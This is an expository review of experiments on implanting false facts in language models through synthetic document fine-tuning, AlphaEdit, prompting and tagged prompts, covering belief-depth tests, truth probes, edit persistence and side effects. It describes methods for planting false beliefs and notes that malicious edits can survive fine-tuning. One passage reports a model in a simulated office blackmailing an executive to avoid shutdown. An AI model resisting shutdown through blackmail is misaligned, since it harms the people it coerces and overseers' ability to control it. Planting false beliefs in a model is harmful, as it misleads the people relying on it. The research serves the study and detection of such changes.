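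Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using AlphaEdit, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) and the best of 20 system prompts. Nine of the facts were egregious, five were subtle, five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff and five concerned later events. One egregious fact was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

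The judge that compared each answer with the false and true descriptions was Claude 4 Sonnet. Answers that it called ambiguous didn't count:

belief rate = false-world answers / (false-world answers + true-world answers).

The belief rate leaves out answers that could fit either belief, so a high rate can rest on few answers. If 20 answers out of 100 assume 450°F, 5 assume 350°F and 75 could fit either, the rate is 80 per cent, based on only 25 answers. The rate also leaves out refusals, which were common for events after the cutoff. On open-ended questions about these events, the unaltered model declined to answer about half the time and the SDF model about a fifth of the time.

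### Using the fact without a reminder

Downstream tasks give the model a job in which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. Causal implication questions are about a direct consequence of the fact but don't mention it. For the cakes, one is about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens need more protection. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of a quantity that depends on the fact through several steps. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

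The system prompt and SDF both did well on these tests, while AlphaEdit did poorly. In downstream tasks, the prompted and SDF models used the implanted fact consistently unless it was egregious. The implanted facts sometimes affected distantly related beliefs. For example, a model taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The SDF documents were all in English, but the models believed the facts just as strongly in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

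Slocum and colleagues wrote the false after-cutoff facts by taking surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and saying they hadn't happened. A model with no information about a surprising event would sensibly guess that it hadn't happened, so the unaltered model already favoured many of these false facts. A high score on them is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on another kind of fact.

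Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, because the judge's instructions varied. An answer that never mentioned the false fact usually counted as belief in the true one in the test of causal implications, but as ambiguous in the Fermi test.

An answer can also mention a fact without depending on it. One of the subtle facts was that traders unconsciously favour prices set by Fibonacci ratios. The three models estimated the yearly tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance in the north-eastern United States. The SDF model cited the invented research and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but estimated $23 million. That is almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the fact. Each model answered only once, and another run might give different numbers. Comparing many estimates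 from models with and without the implanted fact would show whether the fact changes the result.

### Keeping the fact under pressure

In the self-scrutiny test, a system prompt tells the model that its recent fine-tuning taught it something false, and asks it to answer from common sense and first principles. In the critique test, the model reads a text that assumes cakes bake at 450°F and has to identify what is false in it. In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet spends four turns pointing out contradictions and trying to convince the model that the new belief is false.

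In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The implanted fact was that they had approved it by 52 to 48 per cent. Under the self-scrutiny prompt, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that it had failed.

The table summarises how strongly each route's models held the implanted facts.

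| Test | Best system prompt | AlphaEdit | SDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream tasks | Strong, except for egregious facts | Weak | Strong, except for egregious facts |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | Mostly strong | Weak | Mostly strong |
| Self-scrutiny | Large drop | Weak | Slight drop |
| Critique | Large drop | Weak | Strong, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gives way | Weak | Strong for most classes |

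Even with SDF, whether a model believed an egregious fact could depend on the task. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the wrong law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when it had to criticise a text that stated it. In another test, the model saw the full true and false descriptions together and had to say which was more likely. Neither SDF nor prompting produced much belief in egregious facts in this test.

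The debate may be an easier test than it sounds. In the published debate with the SDF model about Kansas, Claude argued that such a narrow vote couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, but never said that the amendment had failed, which would have tested the belief harder. The SDF model responded with details from its universe context, such as high turnout in rural counties.

In a separate experiment, SDF models believed the implanted facts much less after a simulated web search returned the full true description. But for most classes of fact, the unaltered model accepted the false fact about as readily when the search returned the false description. If a model drops a belief after a contrary search result, that is therefore only weak evidence that the belief was shallow, because models drop facts learned in pretraining in the same way.

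In their main comparison, Slocum and colleagues put the false fact in a system prompt. When they tried placing the descriptions in several parts of the input, the descriptions had the least effect in the system prompt and the most as search results. A search result might therefore have produced a firmer belief, although it would still have been only text in the model's input.

### More reasoning, and the possibility of pretence

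A model might also reject a false belief if it reasoned for longer. To test this, Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six of the facts, none from after the cutoff, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, requested increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, or fixed the number of reasoning tokens. None of these methods consistently weakened belief. The model switched between the false claim and the true one during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

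The researchers didn't examine reasoning beyond 1,200 tokens, because the model began to repeat itself after that point. They also suspect that current training doesn't teach models to question firmly held beliefs. The result may therefore reflect how this model reasons as much as how deep its beliefs are.

Another possibility is that SDF models are just playing along. To check, Slocum and colleagues told the unaltered model to pretend that a false fact was true. It kept up the pretence well on direct questions but poorly when it also had to scrutinise its reasoning. For subtle and before-cutoff facts, it gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did when a wrong answer would cause real harm. This is good evidence that the SDF model was doing something other than following an instruction to pretend.

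Changing the training text led to a similar conclusion. When the researchers labelled every document as a fake inserted to make models believe something false, belief weakened only in egregious facts. But when they trained a model on conversations that told it to pretend a false claim was true, it no longer believed the claim once they removed the instruction. They think this training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

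### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

Most of the 24 facts fit AlphaEdit awkwardly because they are stories with several parts, which Slocum and colleagues had to split into single sentences. The Kansas story includes a vote, a margin, a campaign and a law blocked in court, and AlphaEdit's formula doesn't connect these parts. One fact, that arithmetic gives different results in different places, hardly has a subject and an object.

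Using many different rewrites of each claim, in case the method needed more data, did not consistently improve the results. The edited models often picked up one aspect or consequence of a story without the rest, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that inserts each sentence separately.

According to the appendix, the edit changed the "up-projection" matrix of one MLP layer, which would be W_in. But AlphaEdit's formula is for W_out, and its developers spread the change over several layers. The description may contain a mistake, but if it is accurate, the experiment didn't test AlphaEdit in its usual form.

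The results are good evidence against using AlphaEdit to implant a detailed story, but much weaker evidence that directly editing one simple fact produces a shallower belief than teaching the same fact with SDF. A fairer comparison would use facts that fit in one sentence, confirm that each edit worked on its own prompt, and then run the belief-depth tests. AlphaEdit might still do badly, because a direct edit of a single fact often fails to carry over to that fact's consequences.

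### What ordinary truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones. They trained it on 200 statements about ordinary entities, for example about whether a particular airline is a company or an artist. The probe used the vectors at the final token in layer 35 of the altered Llama 3.3 70B, and it worked on other sets of simple true and false statements.

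The researchers then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact. A question counted as showing implanted belief only if the probe classified the implanted answer (such as "450°F") as true and the correct answer (such as "350°F") as false. Both prompting and SDF scored highly on most facts, but not on the most egregious ones.

A probe of the model's internals can classify a prompted fact as true even though the model abandons it under pressure, probably because the probe's reading depends on the context. When the researchers added the self-scrutiny prompt, the reading fell more for prompted models than for SDF models. The probe seems to measure what the model treats as true in the current text, which a system prompt can change. In Smolin and Wilder's terms, it would then measure the belief of an instance, which need not outlast the prompt.

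The probe was less reliable on statements formatted as a chat. Implanted facts scored as only moderately true in that format, and the unaltered model's score was also high, so a high score there is weak evidence of an implanted belief.

### Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods

The ordinary probe learns to tell true from false using unaltered facts. An adversarial probe also trains on implanted facts, labeled by whether they are actually true. If a single direction in the model's vectors separates implanted falsehoods from truths, this probe may find it. Slocum and colleagues explain in their summary that a successful probe suggests the model "knows" which implanted statements are false, even if its answers don't show it.

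For this test they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B and included another 20 that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on vectors from layer 15 for 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining topic, and repeated this with different topics held out. The true implanted facts were a control, because without them the probe could have succeeded just by detecting which topics came from synthetic documents.

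The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every after-cutoff fact implanted by SDF and three of the five before-cutoff facts. The after-cutoff result is less surprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. The three before-cutoff misses are stronger evidence of deep belief, because the model's pretraining data contradicted those facts.

The two kinds of probe were run on different models, so their results need to be compared with care. The 70-billion-parameter model held one implanted fact at a time, while the 8-billion-parameter model held 40 at once and was trained without the usual web text. In other tests on models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models believed implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. Model size is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but implanting 40 facts together could still have had an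 effect.

### Why detection need not mean disbelief

An adversarial probe can succeed by detecting a difference between implanted falsehoods and truths that has nothing to do with whether the model believes them. Slocum and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of many simpler features, to see which features pushed the probe towards "true" or "false".

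Some of the features were expected, such as one for conspiracy theories and one for false geographical claims, both of which pushed the probe towards "false". Others responded to things being normal, conventional or cautious, and pushed it towards "true". The researchers attribute this second group to the training documents, which used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text. The probe may therefore have learned partly to recognise facts that the documents called surprising. A model could still believe such facts, just as a person can remember that octopuses have three hearts as a surprising fact without doubting it.

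The true implanted facts only partly control for this. They came from the same document generator, but documents about a true fact are probably less likely to call it unexpected. When the researchers left these facts out of the probe's training, the probe classified more of the before-cutoff falsehoods as false, though it still often classified two of them as true.

Features for hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at nearly the speed of light, also pushed the probe towards "false", and these are harder to dismiss. If the model represents an implanted fact somewhat like a thought experiment, it might use the fact when a question invites it and drop it when its answer has real consequences. Nobody has tested whether facts that activate these features more strongly are also easier to dislodge. A causal test would shift the vectors along the probe's direction.

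If the probe fails to detect an implanted fact, that doesn't prove the model believes it either. The probe tested for a linear separation in one layer, and a different kind of probe, or one in another layer, might have detected the facts it missed.

### One model that believes any tagged fact

SDF needs a separate training run for every new set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. Each training example has a fact in the tag, followed by a synthetic document that treats the fact as true. The loss covers only the document. By training on many facts, the model learns to write as though whatever is in the tag were common knowledge.

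When the model was trained on these documents alone, false facts appeared in its answers even when the tag was missing. The full training mixture therefore also includes true facts in the tag, and ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact. After training, a user puts a new fact in the tag and talks to the model as usual.

The tests counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, either in the answer or in its written reasoning. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that counted as belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

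These figures may be somewhat high because they seem to count some answers that cite the prompt as successes. When such answers count as failures, the appendix gives about 0.54 after training on 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000. The same program also generated both the training and test facts. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, the stricter rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000.

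On causal implications and Fermi estimates, the model used a tagged fact nearly as often as a model given a separate SDF run for that fact, but in downstream tasks it cited the prompt much more often. Facts about events after the training cutoff are among the easiest to implant with ordinary SDF, but they were a weak point here. The model had no earlier knowledge of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

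Beliefs from the tag also gave way more easily than beliefs trained in with a separate SDF run for each fact. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed that authoritative references contradicted it. The original Qwen3-8B kept asserting a false tagged fact through both objections in 0.6 per cent of conversations, and the prompt-conditioned model did so in 47 per cent. The models with separate SDF runs did so more often, though they were tested on fewer facts. They also did better on questions that assumed the true fact.

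To stop the model from citing the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded an answer only if it acted on the fact and never cited the tag or system prompt as the source. The belief rate then matched that of per-fact SDF on some tests. But this reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so Sutradhar and Roger were training the model on the measure they used to judge success. They warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Results on the other tests were mixed. The share of conversations in which the model kept its position through both objections rose from 47 to 55 per cent, but its score on questions that assumed the true fact fell slightly.

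After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 per cent of the unseen facts, but its belief rate without citing the prompt was at most 20 per cent. This suggests that in most cases where it appeared to believe a fact, it was following the tag.

Tagged facts about the model's own situation also had little effect. Sutradhar and Roger ran a simulated office scenario in which Qwen3.6-27B, after both kinds of training, could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did so in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact and in 8 of 120 when told in a tagged fact that the scenario was real. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed facts of this kind.

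### Looking for signs of doubt

Training that targets the belief rate makes the model's answers less trustworthy as evidence, so Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs that the model registered a tagged fact as false. They used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It first estimates how a change in a middle-layer vector would change the final vector, then applies the model's usual output steps:

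reading at layer l = W_U · norm(J_l h_l).

Here h_l is the vector at layer l, J_l is a matrix fitted on a small set of texts to approximate that effect, norm is the model's final normalisation, and W_U is the matrix that produces the logits. The result is a ranking of vocabulary tokens.

They counted how many of the top ten tokens at each position meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table shows the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3-8B's 36, just after the model had processed the tagged fact.

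| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Per-fact SDF | The false fact it had learned | 0.006 |
| Per-fact SDF | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model showed almost no signal that the tagged fact was false. The SDF models, each trained on one fact, lost this signal for that fact but kept much of it for others, which makes the measure more convincing. The result was similar with a lens fitted separately to each trained model, so a poor fit between lens and model doesn't explain it.

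But the training seems to have reduced this signal more widely. When Sutradhar and Roger put ordinary false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. For statements inside the tag, the trained models' count was at most 0.01. Part of the low count may therefore come from the models becoming less suspicious of system prompts in general, rather than from believing a particular fact.

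The reading also failed to show which beliefs were firm. Before reinforcement learning, a fact's falsity count had almost no correlation (0.03) with how often the model held on to the fact under objections, possibly because most counts were close to zero. After reinforcement learning the correlation was −0.37, so the model tended to give up facts with higher counts more often. The lens can support a claim that the model believes a fact when the model's answers also suggest belief, but a low count alone can't establish it.

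### When the word belief fits

Belief here means a disposition to behave in certain ways, so the main evidence for it has to be the model's behaviour across varied tasks. Readings of the model's internal state help to distinguish belief from pretence, but an ordinary truth probe can classify a fact as true when it was only given in the prompt, and an adversarial probe can pick out a fact because of how the documents used to teach it were written.

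By this standard, Llama 3.3 70B usually believed the plausible facts that SDF implanted, because it used them without a reminder and kept them when told to doubt itself. The before-cutoff facts that the adversarial probe failed to detect in the smaller model are further evidence of belief. For an egregious fact such as inverse cube gravity, naming the tasks in which the model relies on it is more accurate than saying the model believes it, since the same model can use the fact in a calculation and then call it an error.

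A system prompt produces something closer to a working assumption than a belief. The model reasons from it, often over several steps, until someone asks what it really thinks. Prompt-conditioned SDF makes the assumption firmer, but not as firm as training on the fact itself does. AlphaEdit's results on these stories don't justify calling what it produces a belief, but they also don't show how deeply it could implant a simple fact.

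The test shouldn't require a model to hold out against every objection, because a model ought to give up a false belief when the evidence is good enough. The fair comparison is with a fact that nobody has changed, as it is for the protests that Cao and colleagues put to edited models. If, in the same kind of debate, the model argues that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome about as well as it argues that the Colosseum is, it holds the two beliefs equally firmly.

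## Keeping the change without damaging the model

A model changed to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may stop doing so after someone edits other facts, trains it for a new task or rewrites its system prompt. The change can also damage other abilities, such as arithmetic or telling real companies from invented ones, and questions about the tower don't reveal this damage. Which of these problems is likely depends on whether the change came from prompting, weight editing or fine-tuning.

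### Many edits to the same matrix

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add each new update to matrices that already contain the earlier ones. After n edits, a matrix that started as W₀ is

W_n = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n.

After n edits, the output for the Louvre's key q has moved by Δ₁q + Δ₂q + … + Δ_nq. Each term may be tiny, but nothing removes it later. Suppose every edit shifts the Louvre's value by 1 per cent of its length. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of n, to about 10 per cent after 100 edits and 100 per cent after 10,000. If they all point the same way, the total reaches 100 per cent after 100 edits. The tower's new value drifts too, because every later update also acts on its key.

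Gupta and colleagues (2024), as cited by Suresh and Hariharan, describe the result as gradual and then catastrophic forgetting. Unrelated behaviour drifts a little with each round of edits, and eventually the model fails altogether. The sudden failure makes sense if later layers produce useful output only for vectors like those they received in training. Once the drift is about as large as the signal, those layers stop working properly, and the next edit starts from a damaged model.

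### What held up in the AlphaEdit reproduction

AlphaEdit's null-space projection should prevent this build-up for the keys it protects, because if no single update affects a key, the sum of the updates doesn't either. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested this with the official code, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives percentages for CounterFact.

| Model | Edited prompt, original paper | Edited prompt, reproduced | Paraphrases, reproduced | Neighbouring subjects, before → after |
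|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98.9 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 → 69.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 → 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 → 75.7 |

The main editing scores therefore held up, as did the loss of 8 to 21 points on neighbouring subjects that the original paper reported. Protecting a sample of keys evidently doesn't preserve all the knowledge stored in the model.

The reproduction did not match the original results for the quality of the edited models' writing. A consistency score, which compares generated text with reference text about the new object, was 32.4 for Llama 3 8B in the original paper and 3.4 in the reproduction. The unedited model scored only 3.6, so the text-generation code was probably faulty. Replacing that code brought the unedited baseline closer to the published values, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Either the edits damage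 the models' writing in a way that the probability scores don't measure, or another bug remains.

AlphaEdit's results varied across newer models. In Qwen2.5-3B, it succeeded on 99.8 per cent of edited prompts and lowered the score on neighbouring subjects by only 4 points. It also worked well on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Gemma-2-2B reached only 45 per cent on edited prompts, perhaps because it normalises the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, which would rescale the value AlphaEdit had calculated. Phi-3 scored 46 per cent before editing and 49 after. The unedited Phi-3 already gave "Paris" and "Berlin" about the same probability where only one was right, which suggests a fault in the set-up rather than in the editing method. Suresh and Hariharan instead suspect the model's fused weight matrices.

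The study then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows success on the edited prompts, in per cent.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

These are preference scores, so a model that chose at random would get 50. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored between 46 and 52 on edited prompts, paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, which shows that they no longer distinguished between the two objects. If they had gone back to their old answers, they would have scored low on the edits and high on the neighbours.

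Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the directions that the projection leaves free. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 entries, so 10,000 edits can't each have their own direction. But this doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered, since later edits don't free any directions. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. Repeating the 5,000-edit run with the facts in a different order would help settle this.

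Scores on tests of general ability fell more slowly. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the 10,000th edit. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, mostly after about 5,000 edits. Its results on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, also dropped sharply after 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL declined less, but they started with lower scores on many tests.

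### Keeping edits in a separate matrix

An editor can avoid much of the interference by leaving W₀ alone. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, add a second matrix W_m, which starts as all zeros. With a as the input, the layer's output becomes

W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a),

where m is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Only the columns of W_m that match a one in the mask can change during an edit, so two edits interfere only where their masks overlap. The mask depends on which neurons are most active, which makes it similar for similar questions.

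The program stores each edit's mask. When a question arrives, it finds the stored mask closest to the question's own. If the two overlap enough, the layer uses that edit's columns; otherwise, it leaves W_m out entirely. Wang and colleagues tested up to 15,000 edits, made one at a time, and report a better balance of efficacy, generalization and specificity than earlier methods. The method depends on the mask lookup, so a question about the tower that activates very different neurons could still get the old answer.

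### Whether edits survive later training

Developers often fine-tune an edited model, usually on data unrelated to the edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues measured how many edits survive this in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026). They inserted between 100 and 10,000 facts with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then trained the models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. They tested 254 configurations across GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

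The table gives the success rate on edited zsRE questions, in per cent, after 10,000 edits and then after training on the commonsense questions.

| Editor and model | Before training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| MEMIT, Llama 2 7B | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |
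| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 62.3 | 25.8 | 22.1 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 84.3 | 46.0 | 24.4 |

The share of edits that survived varied widely. Full fine-tuning left most of GPT-J's edits in place but removed most of Llama 2's. Suresh and Hariharan measured a score of 23.7 per cent for an unedited GPT-2 XL on zsRE, so scores between 20 and 26 per cent suggest that training removed nearly all the benefit of the edits. The abstract reports that at most about 25 per cent of successful edits failed after training, which is hard to reconcile with such large falls.

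The measured loss of edits also depends on the benchmark. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered the zsRE score by 30 points but the CounterFact score by only 5. The CounterFact score is easier to maintain because it measures whether the model prefers the new object to the old one, whereas on zsRE the model has to produce the new object.

When an edit stops working, the model may not return to its original answer. In one case, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after training the model answered "London". Some failed edits also began to work after training. Cheng and colleagues noticed that the edits that survived tended to have a common word, such as "English", as the new answer, but they based this on reading examples rather than on a controlled test.

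AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10. Cheng and colleagues suggest that ordinary text doesn't use the directions in which AlphaEdit stores its edits, so the training loss doesn't penalise changes there. But plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys of the training text. If those keys have no component in those directions, the edits stored there should stay as they were. It seems at least as likely that training changes earlier layers, which shifts the tower's key so that it no longer retrieves the edit properly.

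Freezing the edited layers didn't protect the edits. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2, Cheng and colleagues trained only the other layers, and success on CounterFact fell to 60 per cent. Training only the edited layers lowered it to 58 per cent. They conclude that either choice removes more edits than training every layer, after which they say success was 90.55 per cent. In their main results, however, 90.55 is the figure for GPT-2 XL, and the figure for Llama 2 is 56.9. If 56.9 is right, the choice of layers to train makes little difference to how many edits survive. Training only the edited layers taught the new tasks less well, with an average accuracy of 65 per cent compared with 81.

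Anyone who relies on an edit should therefore test it after every training run and reapply it if necessary. Reapplying it means recalculating the keys and values, as well as AlphaEdit's projection, because training has changed the model they came from. GPT-J's results show that edits can also survive fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean data may not remove any malicious edits it contains. Methods designed to reverse edits are a better choice for that.

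Edits can also make later training less effective. In 122 of 144 comparisons, the edited model learned the new tasks less well than an unedited model given the same training. In the worst case, the edited model's accuracy was 36 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the unedited model. When a project needs both fine-tuning and editing, it makes sense to fine-tune first, although Cheng and colleagues tested only editing first.

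### Side effects of synthetic documents

A model trained on thousands of documents about the tower in Rome may mention the move when someone asks about bridges. To check whether the document tag and added web text have prevented this, an editor can give the model a few hundred ordinary requests before and after training and count how often the new fact appears in its answers.

SDF can also make a model more willing to accept that invented things exist, which Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. Their test asks, for example, "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and reads the probabilities of the next word:

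p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional")).

They average p over several wordings and system prompts. The names include real names such as penicillin, well-known fictional names such as the Millennium Falcon, and newly made-up names such as tavoxidine. None of the made-up names in this test appears in the training documents. The model's separation is the average p for real names minus the average p for made-up names. A model that told them apart perfectly would have a separation of 100 points.

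After training Qwen3-14B on five false claims, Nutter and colleagues measured its decisiveness, which is how strongly and consistently a model prefers one item to another across many pairs. When decisiveness is low, the model's choices are close to random.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Real–made-up separation | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
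| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The third row is the useful comparison for grafting because both versions believe the false claims about equally. Grafting still does far less damage, so its advantage isn't just a result of weaker belief.

The drift was worse in models trained on documents about a hidden behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, the separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 to 31, and the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. Separation also fell when measured with a linear probe, but mainly because real things looked less real, whereas in the word probabilities made-up things looked more real.

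Training a model on a single false fact is enough to cause some drift. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on about 10,000 documents about one fact. They paired every fictional name with a real one of the same kind, such as "orrenite" with the mineral olivine. The average probability the models assigned to an invented thing being real rose from 0.8 to 34 per cent. For famous fiction it rose only from 0.2 to 6 per cent, and belief in real things hardly changed.

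Nutter and colleagues think SDF interferes with what the model learned in chat training. Their results on OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training, support this. An adapter trained before any chat training lowered the final model's separation from 72.1 to 69.5, while adapters trained at later stages lowered it to between 42 and 49.

Researchers have measured several ways to limit the drift:

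- Grafting avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up names in the false-fact test. In a hidden-behaviour test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, it avoided only 37 per cent.
- Document tags lowered Qwen3-14B's average belief in made-up names from 59 to 28 per cent after ordinary SDF on a hidden behaviour, and from 23 to 10 per cent after grafting. They also weakened the trained behaviour.
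- Prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to accept any tagged fact, raised belief in invented things to 12 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for separate SDF runs.
- Adding the documents before chat training almost eliminated the drift in Qwen3-14B, but this requires repeating the chat training.

The last of these experiments also shows why a test of general knowledge isn't enough. After ordinary SDF with full fine-tuning, the average score on several ability tests stayed at 38, but accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82 to 3 per cent. With grafting, it fell to 65 per cent.

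### How long a prompted fact lasts

Prompting does not damage the weights, but the change ends when the text leaves the context. This can happen in the middle of a conversation if the software drops or summarises old messages. Sending the text in a system prompt with every request avoids this, but the model must then process it each time. If the account of the tower's sale takes 300 tokens and the service handles 100,000 requests a day, the model processes 30 million extra tokens daily. That is more than the 20 million tokens of documents that Slocum and colleagues generated to implant one fact. Caching can reduce the computation needed for the repeated text, but the text still takes up room in the context.

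A prompted fact may also weaken while it is still in the context. The evidence that length alone causes this is indirect, and when Fouilhé and colleagues inserted an unrelated paragraph, it had opposite effects in different models. These results don't establish whether a fact will last for fifty turns.

Objections are a clearer danger, though the usual test also measures whether the model accepted the fact in the first place. In Sutradhar and Roger's conversations, the unmodified Qwen3-8B almost never kept to a prompted fact through two objections. But a conversation counted as a success only if the model had also accepted the fact in its first answer, so some of the failures may have been immediate rejections rather than beliefs the model later gave up. Recording the answer after every turn would separate the two. A second set of conversations, equally long but without objections, would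 show the effect of length alone.

### When to test again

The minimum protocol gives a baseline for the changed model. Later tests should use the same questions and settings, so that any difference in score comes from a change in the model.

| Event | What to test again | What to do if scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch of direct edits | The new edits, a random sample of earlier ones that includes some of the oldest, neighbouring subjects, and freely written answers | Return to the last good copy of the weights and try a smaller batch or a separate edit memory |
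| Every 1,000 direct edits | General knowledge, reading, mathematics and refusals | Stop adding edits to the same matrices |
| Each later training run, whatever its purpose | Every edit that matters, with paraphrases, and any unwanted edit that the training should have removed | Reapply the wanted edits, and use a reversal method on the unwanted ones |
| Each SDF run | The real-or-fictional test, mentions of the fact in unrelated answers, mathematics and general ability | Try grafting or document tags, then check that the belief is still strong enough |
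| Each prompt revision or change of model | Several question forms, unrelated questions, objections, and conversations as long as those in real use | Restore the previous prompt or model while testing alternatives |

Direct editing needs the closest monitoring between 2,000 and 5,000 edits, because all four models in the AlphaEdit reproduction broke down in that range. Testing a random sample of 200 earlier edits is enough to catch such a collapse. If 95 per cent of the sample still works, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so detecting a smaller decline requires a larger sample or several tests in a row.

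The real-or-fictional test needs a baseline from the same model in the same chat format. One unmodified version of OLMo-3-32B gave real things an average probability of 77 per cent of being real, compared with 94 per cent for another version, possibly because of how its format handles reasoning. Without that baseline, someone editing the model could mistake an effect of the format for damage from training.
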